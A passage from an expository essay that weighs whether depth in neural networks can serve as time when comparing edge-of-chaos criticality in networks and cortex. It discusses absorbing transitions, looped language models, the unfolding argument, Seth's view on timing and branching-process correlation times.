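A more demanding comparison uses absorbing phase transitions. In an epidemic, the state in which nobody is infected is absorbing, because the disease cannot return without a new source. If each case leads to too few others, the epidemic always dies out, but above a threshold it can persist. Many physicists describe brain criticality in the same way, with a silent network as the absorbing state. In a deep network, the absorbing state is one in which two signals are identical.

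Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of their study of scaling laws, explain why depth can take the place of time. A signal passes through the layers one after another, but through all the units of a layer at once. They measure the difference between two signals by ρ = 1 − c, where c is the correlation coefficient, and near the transition they describe it by

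dρ/dl = γ(σ_w − σ_c)ρ − κρ²

Here σ_c is the critical value of σ_w, and γ and κ are positive constants. The first term makes small differences grow when σ_w is above σ_c and shrink when it is below. The second term limits their growth, because the activation function levels off. This is the standard equation for the simplest absorbing transitions, with l in place of time.

Above the transition, ρ should settle where the terms cancel, at γ(σ_w − σ_c)/κ. Settling should take on the order of 1/(γ|σ_w − σ_c|) layers. The powers to which the distance from the critical point, |σ_w − σ_c|, is raised are called critical exponents. Here they are 1 for ρ and −1 for the number of layers. They match those of mean-field theory, which applies when every unit influences every other, as in fully connected layers. Tamai and colleagues derived the exponents from the length and correlation maps. They also showed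 that the curves for several activation functions coincide after rescaling, except in the first few layers.

The transition also requires many units. In networks up to about 10 units wide, Tamai and colleagues found a negative Lyapunov exponent at every weight strength, so small differences always died out. A chaotic phase appeared only in wider networks. They take this as a reason to call the change a phase transition, which is a collective effect, rather than just a change in the behaviour of an equation.

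Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, provide a harder test. Each unit receives input only from a small neighbourhood in the layer before, so a difference at one point has to spread sideways as it travels deeper. Physicists expect most absorbing transitions with local connections to follow directed percolation, a model of processes such as water seeping down through porous rock. Tamai and colleagues simulated one-dimensional convolutional networks a million times. When they rescaled the results with the known exponents of directed percolation, the curves for different weight strengths nearly coincided. However, they chose the position of the critical point to produce this match, and the match was imperfect close to the transition. The result is therefore consistent with directed percolation but doesn't independently measure the exponents.

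Depth resembles time most clearly in networks with infinitely many channels (parallel sets of units in each layer). At the critical point, a difference in a single pixel spreads over a width that grows as the square root of the depth, just as heat in a metal bar spreads over a distance that grows as the square root of time.

Other physicists have extended the comparison, and *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) counts avalanches over layers. But most of this physics concerns untrained networks, whereas the waking cortex has been learning for years. Tamai and colleagues report that training usually moves the weights away from the critical point unless the network is very wide compared with its depth, and Vock and Meisel found that ordinary training made their networks chaotic.

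### Deep networks in the case for a critical cortex

Neuroscientists also treat layers and time steps as equivalent. Toker and colleagues list deep networks among the systems that process the most information at "this specific critical point", alongside echo state networks (recurrent networks with fixed random connections, in which training changes only the output) and networks of tiny wires, both of which run in time.

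Toker and colleagues cite only one work on deep networks, *Deep Information Propagation* by Schoenholz and colleagues (reference 25). Criticality in that paper concerns only depth, because the quantity that diverges at the edge of chaos is a number of layers. Its experiments examine how far signals travel and how deep networks train. They do not measure the amount of information in ongoing activity, as Toker and colleagues do in the cortex.

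The citation thus supports a weaker claim than the sentence it accompanies, and it is not essential to Toker and colleagues' argument. When they introduce their hypothesis that information peaks at the edge of chaos, they cite four other works on systems that evolve over time. The list shows that they regarded deep networks as another example of the same phenomenon, but it contains no separate reason for doing so.

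### The objection that the weights change

Each layer has its own weights, whereas the cortex uses largely the same connections from one moment to the next. A deep network is still formally a dynamical system, but a non-autonomous one, meaning that the rule for updating its state changes from step to step. The cortex is also non-autonomous, since its connections change as it learns and its sensory input changes constantly.

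A more substantial reply is that a random network's weights come from the same distribution at every layer. The matrices differ, so the rule changes from layer to layer, but its statistics stay constant, and so do the length map and χ₁. *The edge of chaos* (Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021) develops a field theory for both recurrent and feedforward networks and explicitly assumes "time- (i.e., layer-) translation invariance" away from the input and output.

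Physicists also treat time steps as layers. A recurrent network's weights stay fixed, but *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) assumes for its calculations that they are redrawn at every time step. Under this assumption, running the network for T steps is the same as passing an input through T layers. If the approximation is good enough to locate chaos in a system that runs in time, the change of weights between layers cannot by itself make chaos over depth a different phenomenon from chaos over time.

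This reply depends on the layers' weights being random. Training adjusts each layer separately, so a common distribution may no longer describe them all. The stretch can then differ from layer to layer, and a single exponent, like the 0.368 that Kent calculated for ResNet18, is only an average over the network.

### The objection that depth is finite

A network has a finite number of layers, while phase transitions and Lyapunov exponents are exact only in infinite systems. Kent therefore has to limit the addition of layer numbers to sums no greater than L.

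Supporters of the view reply that every real system is finite. A magnet has a limited number of atoms, and the cortical recordings come in 10-second windows. The perturbational complexity index relies on responses that last only a fraction of a second. In the field theory of Grosvenor and Jefferson, the running time of a recurrent network and the number of layers in a feedforward network both limit how far correlations can extend. Physicists also know how finite systems differ from the infinite ideal. Tamai and colleagues compared networks of 50 to 400 units per layer at the critical point, and the curves coincided after they multiplied ρ by the width and divided the depth by the width.

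This shows that a finite network can be near-critical in a well-defined sense. Whether a particular network is deep enough to behave critically is a separate matter, and the equation for ρ gives an estimate. At the critical point its first term vanishes, and the solution is

ρ(l) = ρ₀ / (1 + κρ₀l)

where ρ₀ is the initial difference. The slow decay in proportion to 1/l, which marks a critical system, begins only once κρ₀l is well above 1. For tanh units with σ_b = 0.3, Tamai and colleagues give κ ≈ 0.233. For two uncorrelated signals, with ρ₀ = 1, the product reaches 1 after about 4 layers. For two signals with a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 430. In a network of nine layers, the difference between the second pair would shrink by only about 2%, too little to tell a critical network from one close to it on either side.

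Tamai and colleagues find a related effect on training. A network at the critical point trains as if it were in the ordered phase when κL is too small, and in the chaotic phase when κL is too large. The effect of being at the edge of chaos therefore depends on the network's depth.

### Physics, function and consciousness

Researchers who treat depth as time make claims of differing strength. Kent uses the idea to study robustness to small changes in the input. Tamai and colleagues claim shared physics, with common equations and exponents. Vock and Meisel also claim a shared function, in that both brains and artificial networks work best near criticality. None of them claims that a network near criticality is conscious.

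Tamai and colleagues mention consciousness only briefly. They note that brains away from criticality are often in an altered or abnormal state of consciousness, but that signs of criticality do not show that a system can perform intellectual tasks. Their suggestion for neuroscience concerns memory, which they relate to the constant κ. This constant describes how fast the difference between two inputs fades from one hidden layer to the next in a critical network. It varies along the edge of chaos, although the exponents do not. Tamai and colleagues hope researchers will find ways to measure similar features in real neural systems, because the exponents alone do not capture them.

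Shared exponents are also weak evidence that two systems are alike in other ways. Tamai and colleagues point out that a transition between two kinds of turbulence in liquid crystals has the same exponents as a simple model of population growth. Even if a deep network and the cortex shared exponents, a conclusion about consciousness would still need the premise that near-criticality is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of and whatever its steps are. The strong version of the ConCrit hypothesis comes closest to this premise, but Algom and colleagues restrict it to biological systems.

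## The view that time requires the same units to be used again

Kent's definition of a dynamical system does not require successive states to belong to the same thing. The opposing view treats this requirement as essential. On this view, a forward pass is a chain of different parts that each act once, and a system has dynamics in the cortical sense only when it acts on its own earlier state.

### The argument in four steps

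During a ten-second recording from the cortex, the same neurons stay under the electrodes, and each has a history. In a forward pass, a unit in layer 3 takes one value and then plays no further part. The units in layer 4 that receive this value are different units, and in a plain network nothing pairs them with particular units in layer 3. Renumbering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Researchers find the correlation time of the cortex by comparing its activity with its own past, but a single forward pass doesn't allow this comparison.

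Residual networks are a partial exception because their running state keeps the same coordinates from one layer to the next, although each layer acts on that state only once.

In the cortex, the same neurons change state over time, whereas in a deep network, activity varies by position, from one layer to the next. Neuroscientists attribute criticality to the tissue that carries the signals, and a forward pass leaves the network unchanged, even if the signal can be said to change as it moves through the layers.

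If a system follows one fixed rule, a state that recurs leads to the same future as before. The system can therefore settle down, repeat a cycle or vary chaotically without end. Toker and colleagues use these long-run behaviours to distinguish seizures from waking. In a feedforward network, the same pattern of activity in layers 3 and 7 generally leads to different results. Counting the layer number as part of the state restores a single rule, but then no state can recur, because the layer number only increases. Farid surveyed about 200 papers and found studies of periodic orbits in training and in text generation, but none over layers.

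This step needs some care, because the cortex's rule also changes and the cortex never returns exactly to an earlier state either. But it can come close to an earlier pattern of activity in the same neurons and then continue in a similar way.

Finally, when Maschke and colleagues recorded people at rest, brain activity continued for minutes without new input. A forward pass ends at the output, and the network then does nothing until someone gives it another input. In the cortex, an avalanche can re-excite the neurons that started it, so it can last much longer than one crossing of the network, whereas in a network of 20 layers, every avalanche ends by layer 20, whatever its branching ratio.

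### Theories that require recurrence

Two theories of consciousness impose a similar condition. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual cortex is unconscious, and that consciousness begins when feedback from higher areas reaches the neurons that the sweep activated. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes the main evidence. When a person sees a figure against a background, activity in the primary visual cortex rises after about 100 milliseconds, but not if a mask hides the figure or the person is under anaesthesia.

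The forward pass of a network resembles that first sweep. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of ways to assess AI consciousness, concludes that on this theory a purely feedforward system stays unconscious however intelligent it becomes. The review also notes a difficulty for the theory, which is that feedback occurs throughout the brain, including in circuits with no known link to consciousness. Recurrence alone therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

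Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and Christof Koch explain in *Consciousness* (2014) why a feedforward network has a Φ of zero. Its input comes from outside, so the network does not determine its own causes, and its output does not feed back into it.

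Both theories give a condition for consciousness, whereas the four steps above give a condition for cortex-like dynamics. One can accept that a forward pass lacks such dynamics and still reject both theories.

### A classifier closed into a loop

An early study of criticality in trained networks shows what researchers have to add to a forward pass to obtain long-run behaviour. Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, developed a theory of systems of the form

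x(t+1) = f(x(t))

as t goes to infinity. Here x is a list of N numbers, and f is the same function at every step. They ask whether the system ends in an orderly state or in chaos, and place the boundary at

‖J∗‖ / √N = 1

J∗ is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output of f responds to each input, evaluated at the state the system ends up in. Its norm ‖J∗‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared norm divided by N is therefore the average factor by which f multiplies the squared size of a small disturbance. This factor resembles the stretch factor χ₁ but covers one round of the loop instead of one layer.

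An image classifier does not have this form, because it takes in an image and puts out a short list of scores. Feng and colleagues turned it into a loop as follows:

1. They designed the classifier so that a hidden layer near the end had as many units as the image had values. The simplest network took in 784 pixels and had hidden layers of 100 and 784 units, followed by the output layer.
2. They trained it to classify images in the usual way.
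3. They removed the output layer. What remained, f, turned 784 numbers into 784 numbers.
4. They put in an image, applied f, and fed the result back in as if it were another image. They repeated this 500 times.

For convolutional and residual networks, they added a stage that enlarged the last hidden layer to the size of the image, which hardly affected accuracy. In the smaller networks, they calculated the Jacobian norm at the end of the run. In the deepest ones, where this took too much computation, they started two runs from nearly identical images and measured how far apart the runs ended.

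The closed loop can settle on one pattern, repeat a cycle or become chaotic, and these measurements show which it does. A forward pass does none of these, because the classifier in normal use applies f once, to a real image, and never receives its own hidden activity as an input image. All its hidden layers lie within a single time step, so depth is not the time axis in this theory.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless found that the simpler networks made the smallest errors on new images when their loops were near the edge of chaos, and that residual networks moved from chaos towards the edge as they became more accurate. To explain this, they argue that a loop that keeps information about its starting point for many rounds probably also passes on a lot of information in one round. They tested this argument only on the logistic map, because the information is hard to estimate in a system with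 many dimensions. The study therefore supports a correlation between accuracy and the behaviour of an artificial loop, but it does not show that the forward pass is itself at the edge of chaos.

### Text generation

Language models ordinarily run in a loop. In each pass, a transformer calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Depth is the position of a layer within one pass, and time is the number of tokens generated. The text so far is the state carried from one pass to the next. Programs usually store intermediate results from earlier tokens too, but for a given model the text determines these results.

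If time requires the same units to be used again, generating text token by token has much of what a single pass lacks. The same layers act repeatedly on text they helped produce, without new input from outside. But the feedback is narrow, because later tokens can use stored results from earlier ones only at the same layer. The chosen token is therefore the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom, and in a model with about 152,000 possible tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits.

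Farid points out that the text grows with every token, so the process never returns to an earlier state, and "loops" can refer only to repetition in the most recent tokens. Models often repeat phrases in this way at low temperature, a setting at which the program nearly always picks the most likely token.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, compared depth and time in the same language model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They made a tiny change to the numbers that represent the prompt and always selected the most likely next token. Across layers, the resulting difference between runs grew quickly at first, then levelled off and shrank in the last few layers. Across tokens, about 90% of pairs of runs first produced identical text, while the difference remained in the model's internal activity and sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, the runs separated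 rapidly.

The growth of a disturbance over depth therefore did not predict its growth over time. Jaca and colleagues also limited how much of the preceding text the model could use. With windows of intermediate length, the runs never separated, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed a token. This supports the claim that a disturbance lasts only if the system acts on its own past.

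They conclude that language models operate near the edge of chaos. The evidence is good for sensitivity but weaker for closeness to the edge. The runs separate in jumps, so an exponential curve fits their separation poorly, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent. Without one, it is hard to say how far a system is from the edge, where the exponent is zero. Farid likewise lists the exponent of ordinary text generation as unmeasured, but he does report a different sign of criticality over tokens. Nakaishi and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature of GPT-2 and found repetitive text at low temperatures and incoherent text at high ones. At the transition, correlations within the text followed a power law close to that of natural language.

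Researchers can measure an exponent if they change the loop. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) kept the prompt fixed and followed it with a single input. Jones then averaged the numerical representations of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one token, and replaced the old input with the average. The state is then a fixed number of continuous values (896 in the smallest model), the rule that updates it never changes, and states can recur.

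Unlike a forward pass, this loop has long-run behaviour. Depending on the temperature and on a constant push added to the internal activity, it either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, with positive exponents over finite runs. Jones tested a random sample of the chaotic settings in one region, and 74% were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. Jones also proved that the loop has a stable repeating cycle for some settings. The results do not apply directly to ordinary generation, which Jones calls a different system because its context grows.

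A transformer can also sustain chaos when its outputs are numbers. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes one that learned to continue sequences produced by simple equations. When it was fed its own outputs for thousands of steps, its Lyapunov exponent was 0.431, compared with 0.422 for the chaotic equation it was imitating.

### Models that reuse a block of layers

Looped language models feed activity back inside the network, passing it through the same block of layers several times before they produce a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls this "recurrence in depth", but the phrase covers both depth, the position of a layer within the block, and time, the number of the loop. Each loop passes the latent state to the next. This state is the internal activity at every position in the text, and it holds far more information than a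 single token.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes autonomous loops, in which the next state depends only on the current one, from recall networks, which also read the original input again in every loop. A recall network is more like a cortex that keeps receiving the same sensory signal. Both kinds of network apply the same rule in every loop, so they can return to an earlier state.

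*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* reports that many looped models settle into a constant cycle, in which each layer of the block repeats what it did in the previous loop. The activity still changes from layer to layer, but it no longer changes from one loop to the next. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats such fixed points as especially important, because users can run these models for more loops than in training and need the results to stay stable. Activity in a waking cortex does not settle in this way, so reusing the same units makes cortex-like dynamics possible but does not guarantee them.

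Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, provide the most direct measurement of criticality over loops. They reused a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets positions in a sequence exchange information:

x(t+1) = norm[ x(t) + η · (c + A(x(t))) ]

Here x is the latent state, c is the input, A is the attention layer, η is the step size, and norm rescales the result to keep it bounded. They trained such models with 16 loops on Sudoku puzzles and calculated Lyapunov exponents from loop to loop. The accurate models had exponents close to zero. Models that always moved towards a resting state had negative exponents and solved fewer puzzles.

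The largest exponent in the successful models was slightly positive, at about 0.1, so a small disturbance grows roughly fivefold over 16 loops. Toker and colleagues also place the waking cortex slightly on the chaotic side. Unlike networks with separate layers, these models apply the same weights repeatedly to their own earlier results. However, they were much simpler than looped language models and left out several standard parts, including the blocks that process each position separately.

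Other results make it doubtful that good looped models must be critical. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), models with the same design and the same performance can end up in different dynamical phases. Some settle while others keep moving, and researchers do not yet know whether the motion helps the computation or only delays its end. *Parcae* (2026) shows that one earlier design is exactly balanced between growth and decay when its nonlinear operations are left out. Those operations include attention, so the calculation does not show whether the complete model is critical.

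| System | Depth | Time | State carried over | Can the state return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Layers | None, on this view | None | No |
| Loop of Feng and colleagues | Layers inside f | Rounds of the loop | A hidden layer the size of an image | Yes |
| Ordinary text generation | Layers in one pass | Tokens | The text so far | Only recent text can repeat |
| Loop of Jones | Layers in one pass | Rounds of the loop | One averaged token | Yes |
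| Looped language model | Layers in the block | Loops | The latent state | Yes |

### The unfolding argument

If reuse matters so much, a network without it should differ in some way that an experiment can detect. Doerig and colleagues argue that, as far as consciousness is concerned, it need not. Their target is what they call causal structure theories, which make consciousness depend on how the parts of a system interact and not on what the system does. Both recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory belong to this group. The argument has four premises:

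1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that it ties to people's reports of their experience.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their inner workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they want to explain.

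Suppose surgeons replaced the brain's sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still report hearing the rain and enjoying music. If we accept that the patient hears, causal structure theories are false. If we deny it to save such a theory, no experiment could support the theory, and Doerig and colleagues place it outside science.

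The second premise covers two operations. One is the exact unfolding that Kriegeskorte and Golan describe, with a copy of the network for each time step. The other relies on a theorem that a large enough feedforward network can approximate any input–output function, and this approximation need not preserve anything that happens between input and output. In *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures*, Muir (2017) used the second operation, training two-layer networks to predict where a recurrent network would settle. They succeeded even when the recurrent network oscillated before settling, but they reproduced only the end point. Muir discarded inputs for which the recurrent network never settled, so his method has no end point to copy when activity is continuous, as it is in the cortex.

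The distinction matters for criticality because the finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate of stretching per stage. If a recurrent network stretches a small change in its starting state by a factor of 7.4 over 20 steps, its exponent is ln 7.4 / 20, or 0.1 per step. An exact unfolding has 20 layers with the same sequence of states, so its exponent is 0.1 per layer. A two-layer network that computes the same function also stretches the change by a factor of 7.4, but its exponent is 1 per layer. The number of stages therefore changes the size of the exponent but not its sign, which depends only on the function.

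Exact unfolding poses a difficulty for the view that time requires reuse, because any quantity that depends only on the sequence of states is the same over layers as over time. A defender of the view has to say that the successive states must also belong to the same units. This position is coherent and compatible with the third premise, which exempts measurements of inner workings. For example, an electrode would record 20 successive values from one neuron of the recurrent network, but only one value from a unit of the unfolded network.

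The unfolding argument therefore challenges the claim that a network without cortical dynamics must be unconscious whatever it does, but it does not refute the claim that a forward pass lacks those dynamics. A theory that required near-criticality over time for consciousness in every kind of system would face the same dilemma as the two recurrence theories.

Tononi and Koch, who support those theories, had accepted the equivalence of outputs years before. In their view, a feedforward system that behaved exactly like a human would be unconscious. Other critics of the argument dispute its fourth premise, arguing that measures of brain activity are a legitimate part of testing a theory and that forbidding them would rule out nearly every theory of consciousness, not only those based on causal structure. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, also re-examine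 the strict criteria for theories that the argument's supporters recommend.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that integrated information theory separates consciousness from everything measurable, including what people say about their own experience. Yet the theory takes its axioms from such experience. This answer is strong against a theory that allows perfect reports without consciousness, but weaker against the modest use of recurrence as evidence of consciousness in humans, which Doerig and colleagues allow. Feedforward equivalents of recurrent networks usually need many more neurons, and the skull limits the brain's size. Recurrence may therefore reliably accompany consciousness in people without being what consciousness consists of.

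Theories that define consciousness by function avoid the dilemma, and some of them allow depth to serve as pseudo-time. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version in which they explicitly treat each layer as a time step. Each layer of the workspace copies its content to the next, and other processes can read it at any layer. On such a theory, a chain of different units can serve the same function as a lasting state, but only for as many steps as the chain has layers.

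### Recurrence in the algorithm and in the hardware

In a computer, "the same units" can refer to steps in a calculation or to physical circuits. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who derived indicators of AI consciousness from scientific theories, look for recurrence in the algorithm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies this test to several designs. Older recurrent language networks meet it in a limited sense, but a transformer's forward pass does not.

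Hardware can be recurrent when the algorithm is not, and vice versa. An ordinary processor calculates layers 3 and 4 with the same arithmetic circuits and memory, so it physically acts on its own earlier results even when the algorithm is purely feedforward. Conversely, engineers could run a recurrent network on a row of chips, one for each time step, and no chip would be used twice. If reusing circuits were enough, almost every computer program would meet the requirement, so the view needs either the algorithmic reading or a stricter physical one. Integrated information theory needs a stricter physical reading because it depends on the causal structure of the physical system.

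David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), listed the lack of recurrence as one of the main objections to consciousness in language models, and challenged researchers to build models with "genuine recurrence and genuine memory". Looped models have since added recurrence to the algorithm. Whether this is the right kind of recurrence depends on the theory of consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a "pure" version of recurrent processing theory that requires only repeated processing of information, regardless of the material or the task. Under that version, looped models are candidates for consciousness, but a single forward pass is not.

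The algorithmic reading is weaker when the weights are tied. A programmer can write 20 applications of one block as a loop or as a list of 20 identical layers, and the computer produces the same numbers either way, so whether the program counts as recurrent seems to depend on how it was written. An ordinary feedforward network has untied weights and no single block to repeat, so it is clearly not recurrent. The view is therefore most secure for the networks in which physicists first found criticality over depth, and least secure for a looped model with a fixed number of loops.

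## The view that physical duration is needed

A computer can run a looped network in a millisecond or over a year and compute the same values. In the cortex, physics and chemistry set the rates at which activity spreads and fades. If that difference matters, a network needs more than reused units and correctly ordered states to have cortex-like dynamics.

The word "time" covers three properties here: order (which state follows which), rate (how much a process changes per second) and duration (how many seconds it lasts). The layer number gives only the order. Showing a film at half speed keeps the order of its frames but halves its rate and doubles its duration. Slowing the opening and speeding up the ending can change the rates while keeping the order and total duration.

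### Seth's argument about time

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. He uses "computation" in Alan Turing's sense, in which a machine applies a finite set of rules to symbols, one step at a time. Conventional computers, including those that run neural networks, work this way. Seth favours biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

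Seth mentions time briefly, in a list of things neurons do that may lie outside Turing's kind of computation, such as producing electromagnetic fields and releasing chemicals that diffuse freely. He includes fine-grained timing because "only order, not dynamics as such, matters for Turing computation". He says only that mental states could depend on such functions. Later he includes timing in a scenario in which consciousness depends on functional properties that only certain materials can provide, but he leans towards a stronger scenario, in which living material matters in its own right.

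Seth's essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) gives the argument more fully. An algorithm is a sequence of states, and it stays the same algorithm whether a microsecond or a million years passes between one state and the next. A brain cannot pause like that, because living tissue has to work continuously against decay. Conscious experience also seems to flow instead of jumping from state to state. Seth concludes that describing the brain as an algorithm does not adequately capture its biology or conscious experience.

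The claim about algorithms is true by definition, and it applies to both recurrent and feedforward algorithms. But Seth grants that computers, unlike computations, exist in time and use energy to keep their ones and zeros intact. *A Turing Robot Is Not a Turing Machine (Reply to Bernard Baars)* likewise distinguishes Turing's abstract machines from the computers that implement them, which are real dynamical systems with clocks. A forward pass on a chip therefore has a rate and a duration, although engineers design the chip so that neither affects the result.

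The appeal to experience is weaker. A film looks continuous although the projector shows separate pictures, so an impression of flow is little evidence that the process behind it is continuous.

A better case for physical time starts from processes that run at the same time. Seth borrows the example of a steam engine's governor from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and close a valve, reducing the flow of steam. The device calculates nothing, and it works because the arms move while the engine is changing speed. If the arms took an hour to swing out, they would pass through the same positions in the same order but fail to control the engine.

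Many processes in the cortex depend on one another's timing. Two inputs that reach a neuron within a few milliseconds of each other can together make it fire, while the same inputs further apart may not, so their timing is one of the causes of what happens next. In a forward pass, each layer is computed only after the previous one is complete, so the order in which the hardware calculates the units within a layer makes no difference.

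### The functionalist reply

If the engine, the steam and the governor all slowed down by the same factor, the governor would work as before. A functionalist says the same of a brain. If every process in it, including the diffusion of chemicals, ran a thousand times slower, and its surroundings slowed equally, each state would still lead to the same next state and the intervals would keep their proportions. The person would behave as before, only more slowly, and would notice nothing.

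This reply assumes that two systems are mentally identical if they respond identically to the same stimuli by going through the same abstract types of internal state, a principle that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel states in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*. Uniform slowing preserves both the responses and the types of internal state, so the reply answers the argument from timing inside the brain.

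It does not settle what happens if the surroundings keep their normal pace, and functionalists can disagree about that case. In Schwitzgebel's terms, a computational functionalist requires only the right computation, whatever its concrete inputs and outputs are, so speed remains irrelevant. A "bare" functionalist can also require real effects in the world, such as cooking a turkey. On that view, a brain too slow to pull a hand away from a flame may lack something that matters to pain.

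In *Computation & Consciousness*, Giulio Ruffini replies to Seth by defining computation more broadly. He says one dynamical system computes another if simplified descriptions of the two behave identically. Brain rhythms then count as computation, and so does nearly everything else that changes over time. Ruffini still thinks the physical material matters, because it determines how fast a computation runs and how it interacts with its environment, and he expects such details to shape the character of any experience. Seth argues against Turing's narrower notion of computation, so Ruffini's definition does not refute him. It changes the question to which kinds of computation matter, and speed could be part of the answer.

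Johannes Kleiner makes a different objection in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a published commentary on Seth's article. He welcomes the challenge to computational functionalism but doubts that the properties Seth discusses belong only to living things. Some neuromorphic hardware, which imitates features of nerve cells, already uses continuous-time processes and fine-grained timing, and its designers have language models in mind. A theory that tied consciousness to those properties would imply that suitably designed machines are conscious.

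Kleiner also describes a broader functionalism, in which the organisation that makes a system conscious can be any mathematical structure, not only a computation. Such a structure could include rates in seconds, so someone could hold that consciousness requires physical duration without holding that it requires life.

Schwitzgebel argues in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that a biological naturalist who appeals to function must show that some function is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers can't realistically achieve it. Duration alone fails the second condition, because a programmer can make a computer wait for any length of time after each layer. It would be strange if the wait brought the network closer to consciousness, or even to cortical dynamics. A defender of physical time would answer that the network is idle while it waits, whereas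 the cortex stays active. This is reasonable, but it changes the requirement from a certain duration to continuous activity.

### Fifty steps at three speeds

In the cortex, researchers can estimate how long activity lasts from a branching process, a model in which each spike, or nerve impulse, triggers on average m further spikes in the next time step. Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular*, fitted this model to recordings, allowing for additional spikes from outside the network. In the model, the dependence of later activity on present activity falls by the factor m at each step:

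r(k) = b · mᵏ = b · e^(−kΔt/τ), with τ = −Δt / ln m

Here r(k) measures how strongly activity k steps later depends on activity now, Δt is the length of a step, and τ is the correlation time. The constant b depends partly on what fraction of the neurons the electrodes record. Wilting and Priesemann removed the effect of b by comparing many delays, because b lowers the whole curve without changing how fast it decays. A conventional estimate from single neurons in the cat's visual cortex gave a median m of 0.057, while their method gave 0.954.

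They set the time step Δt to 4 milliseconds, roughly the time a spike takes to pass from one neuron to the next. If activity is multiplied by m = 0.98 at each step, ln m is −0.0202 and the correlation time is 198 milliseconds, or 49.5 steps. A layered network that reduced activity by the same factor at every layer would have a decay scale of 49.5 layers, and the time needed to compute those layers would depend on the hardware.

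| Time per step | Steps until the effect falls by a factor of e | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 microseconds | 49.5 | 1 millisecond |
| 4 milliseconds | 49.5 | 198 milliseconds |
| 1 second | 49.5 | 50 seconds |

The slowest run lasts 50,000 times as long as the fastest and produces the same output, so the number of layers does not determine a run's rate or duration. It does not determine relative durations either, because a wide layer can take longer to calculate than a narrow one.

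Measured values are close to the example. Wilting and Priesemann analysed spikes from the prefrontal cortex of macaques during a memory task, the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat, and the hippocampus of rats looking for food. Across sessions, m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.98. Correlation times ranged from about 100 milliseconds to 2 seconds, with a median of 247 milliseconds. The cat's m also rounds to 0.98, but its correlation time was 188 milliseconds. When m is this close to 1, a difference in the third decimal place changes the correlation time considerably.

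The value of m also depends on the time step researchers choose. If they counted spikes in 8-millisecond steps, an m of 0.98 would become 0.98², or about 0.96, while the correlation time would stay at 198 milliseconds. The duration is therefore stable in the cortex, while the factor per step depends on how researchers divide up time. In a layered network, the design fixes the steps, and the duration changes with the computer. This is good evidence that a depth scale and a correlation time are different quantities, even when the same formula gives both.

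The branching parameter m also differs from the stretch factor χ₁. The branching parameter multiplies activity, while χ₁ multiplies the squared size of a difference between two signals. If the difference shrinks to 0.98 of its size at each layer, χ₁ is 0.98², or 0.9604, and the depth scale is 24.7 layers, half the figure in the table.

The signs of the weights create a further mismatch between χ₁ and m. In the random networks of Poole and colleagues, positive and negative weights are equally likely, so a small change in one layer has on average no effect on the total activity of the next. The changes in individual units can still be large, and χ₁ includes them because it uses squared changes, which do not cancel. The branching model tracks only the average number of extra spikes, so a random network can have χ₁ exactly equal to 1 without having anything that corresponds to an m near 1.

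Wilting and Priesemann call the activity they measured reverberating rather than critical, because it lasts for hundreds of milliseconds but still dies away. At m = 0.98, one extra spike leads to a total of about 50 spikes, including itself, whereas at the critical point the average total has no limit. In simulations they could easily distinguish the recorded values from m = 0.9999, for which the correlation time would be 40 seconds. Their results concern how activity spreads and do not show whether the cortex is near the edge of chaos.

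### Which cortical findings depend on seconds

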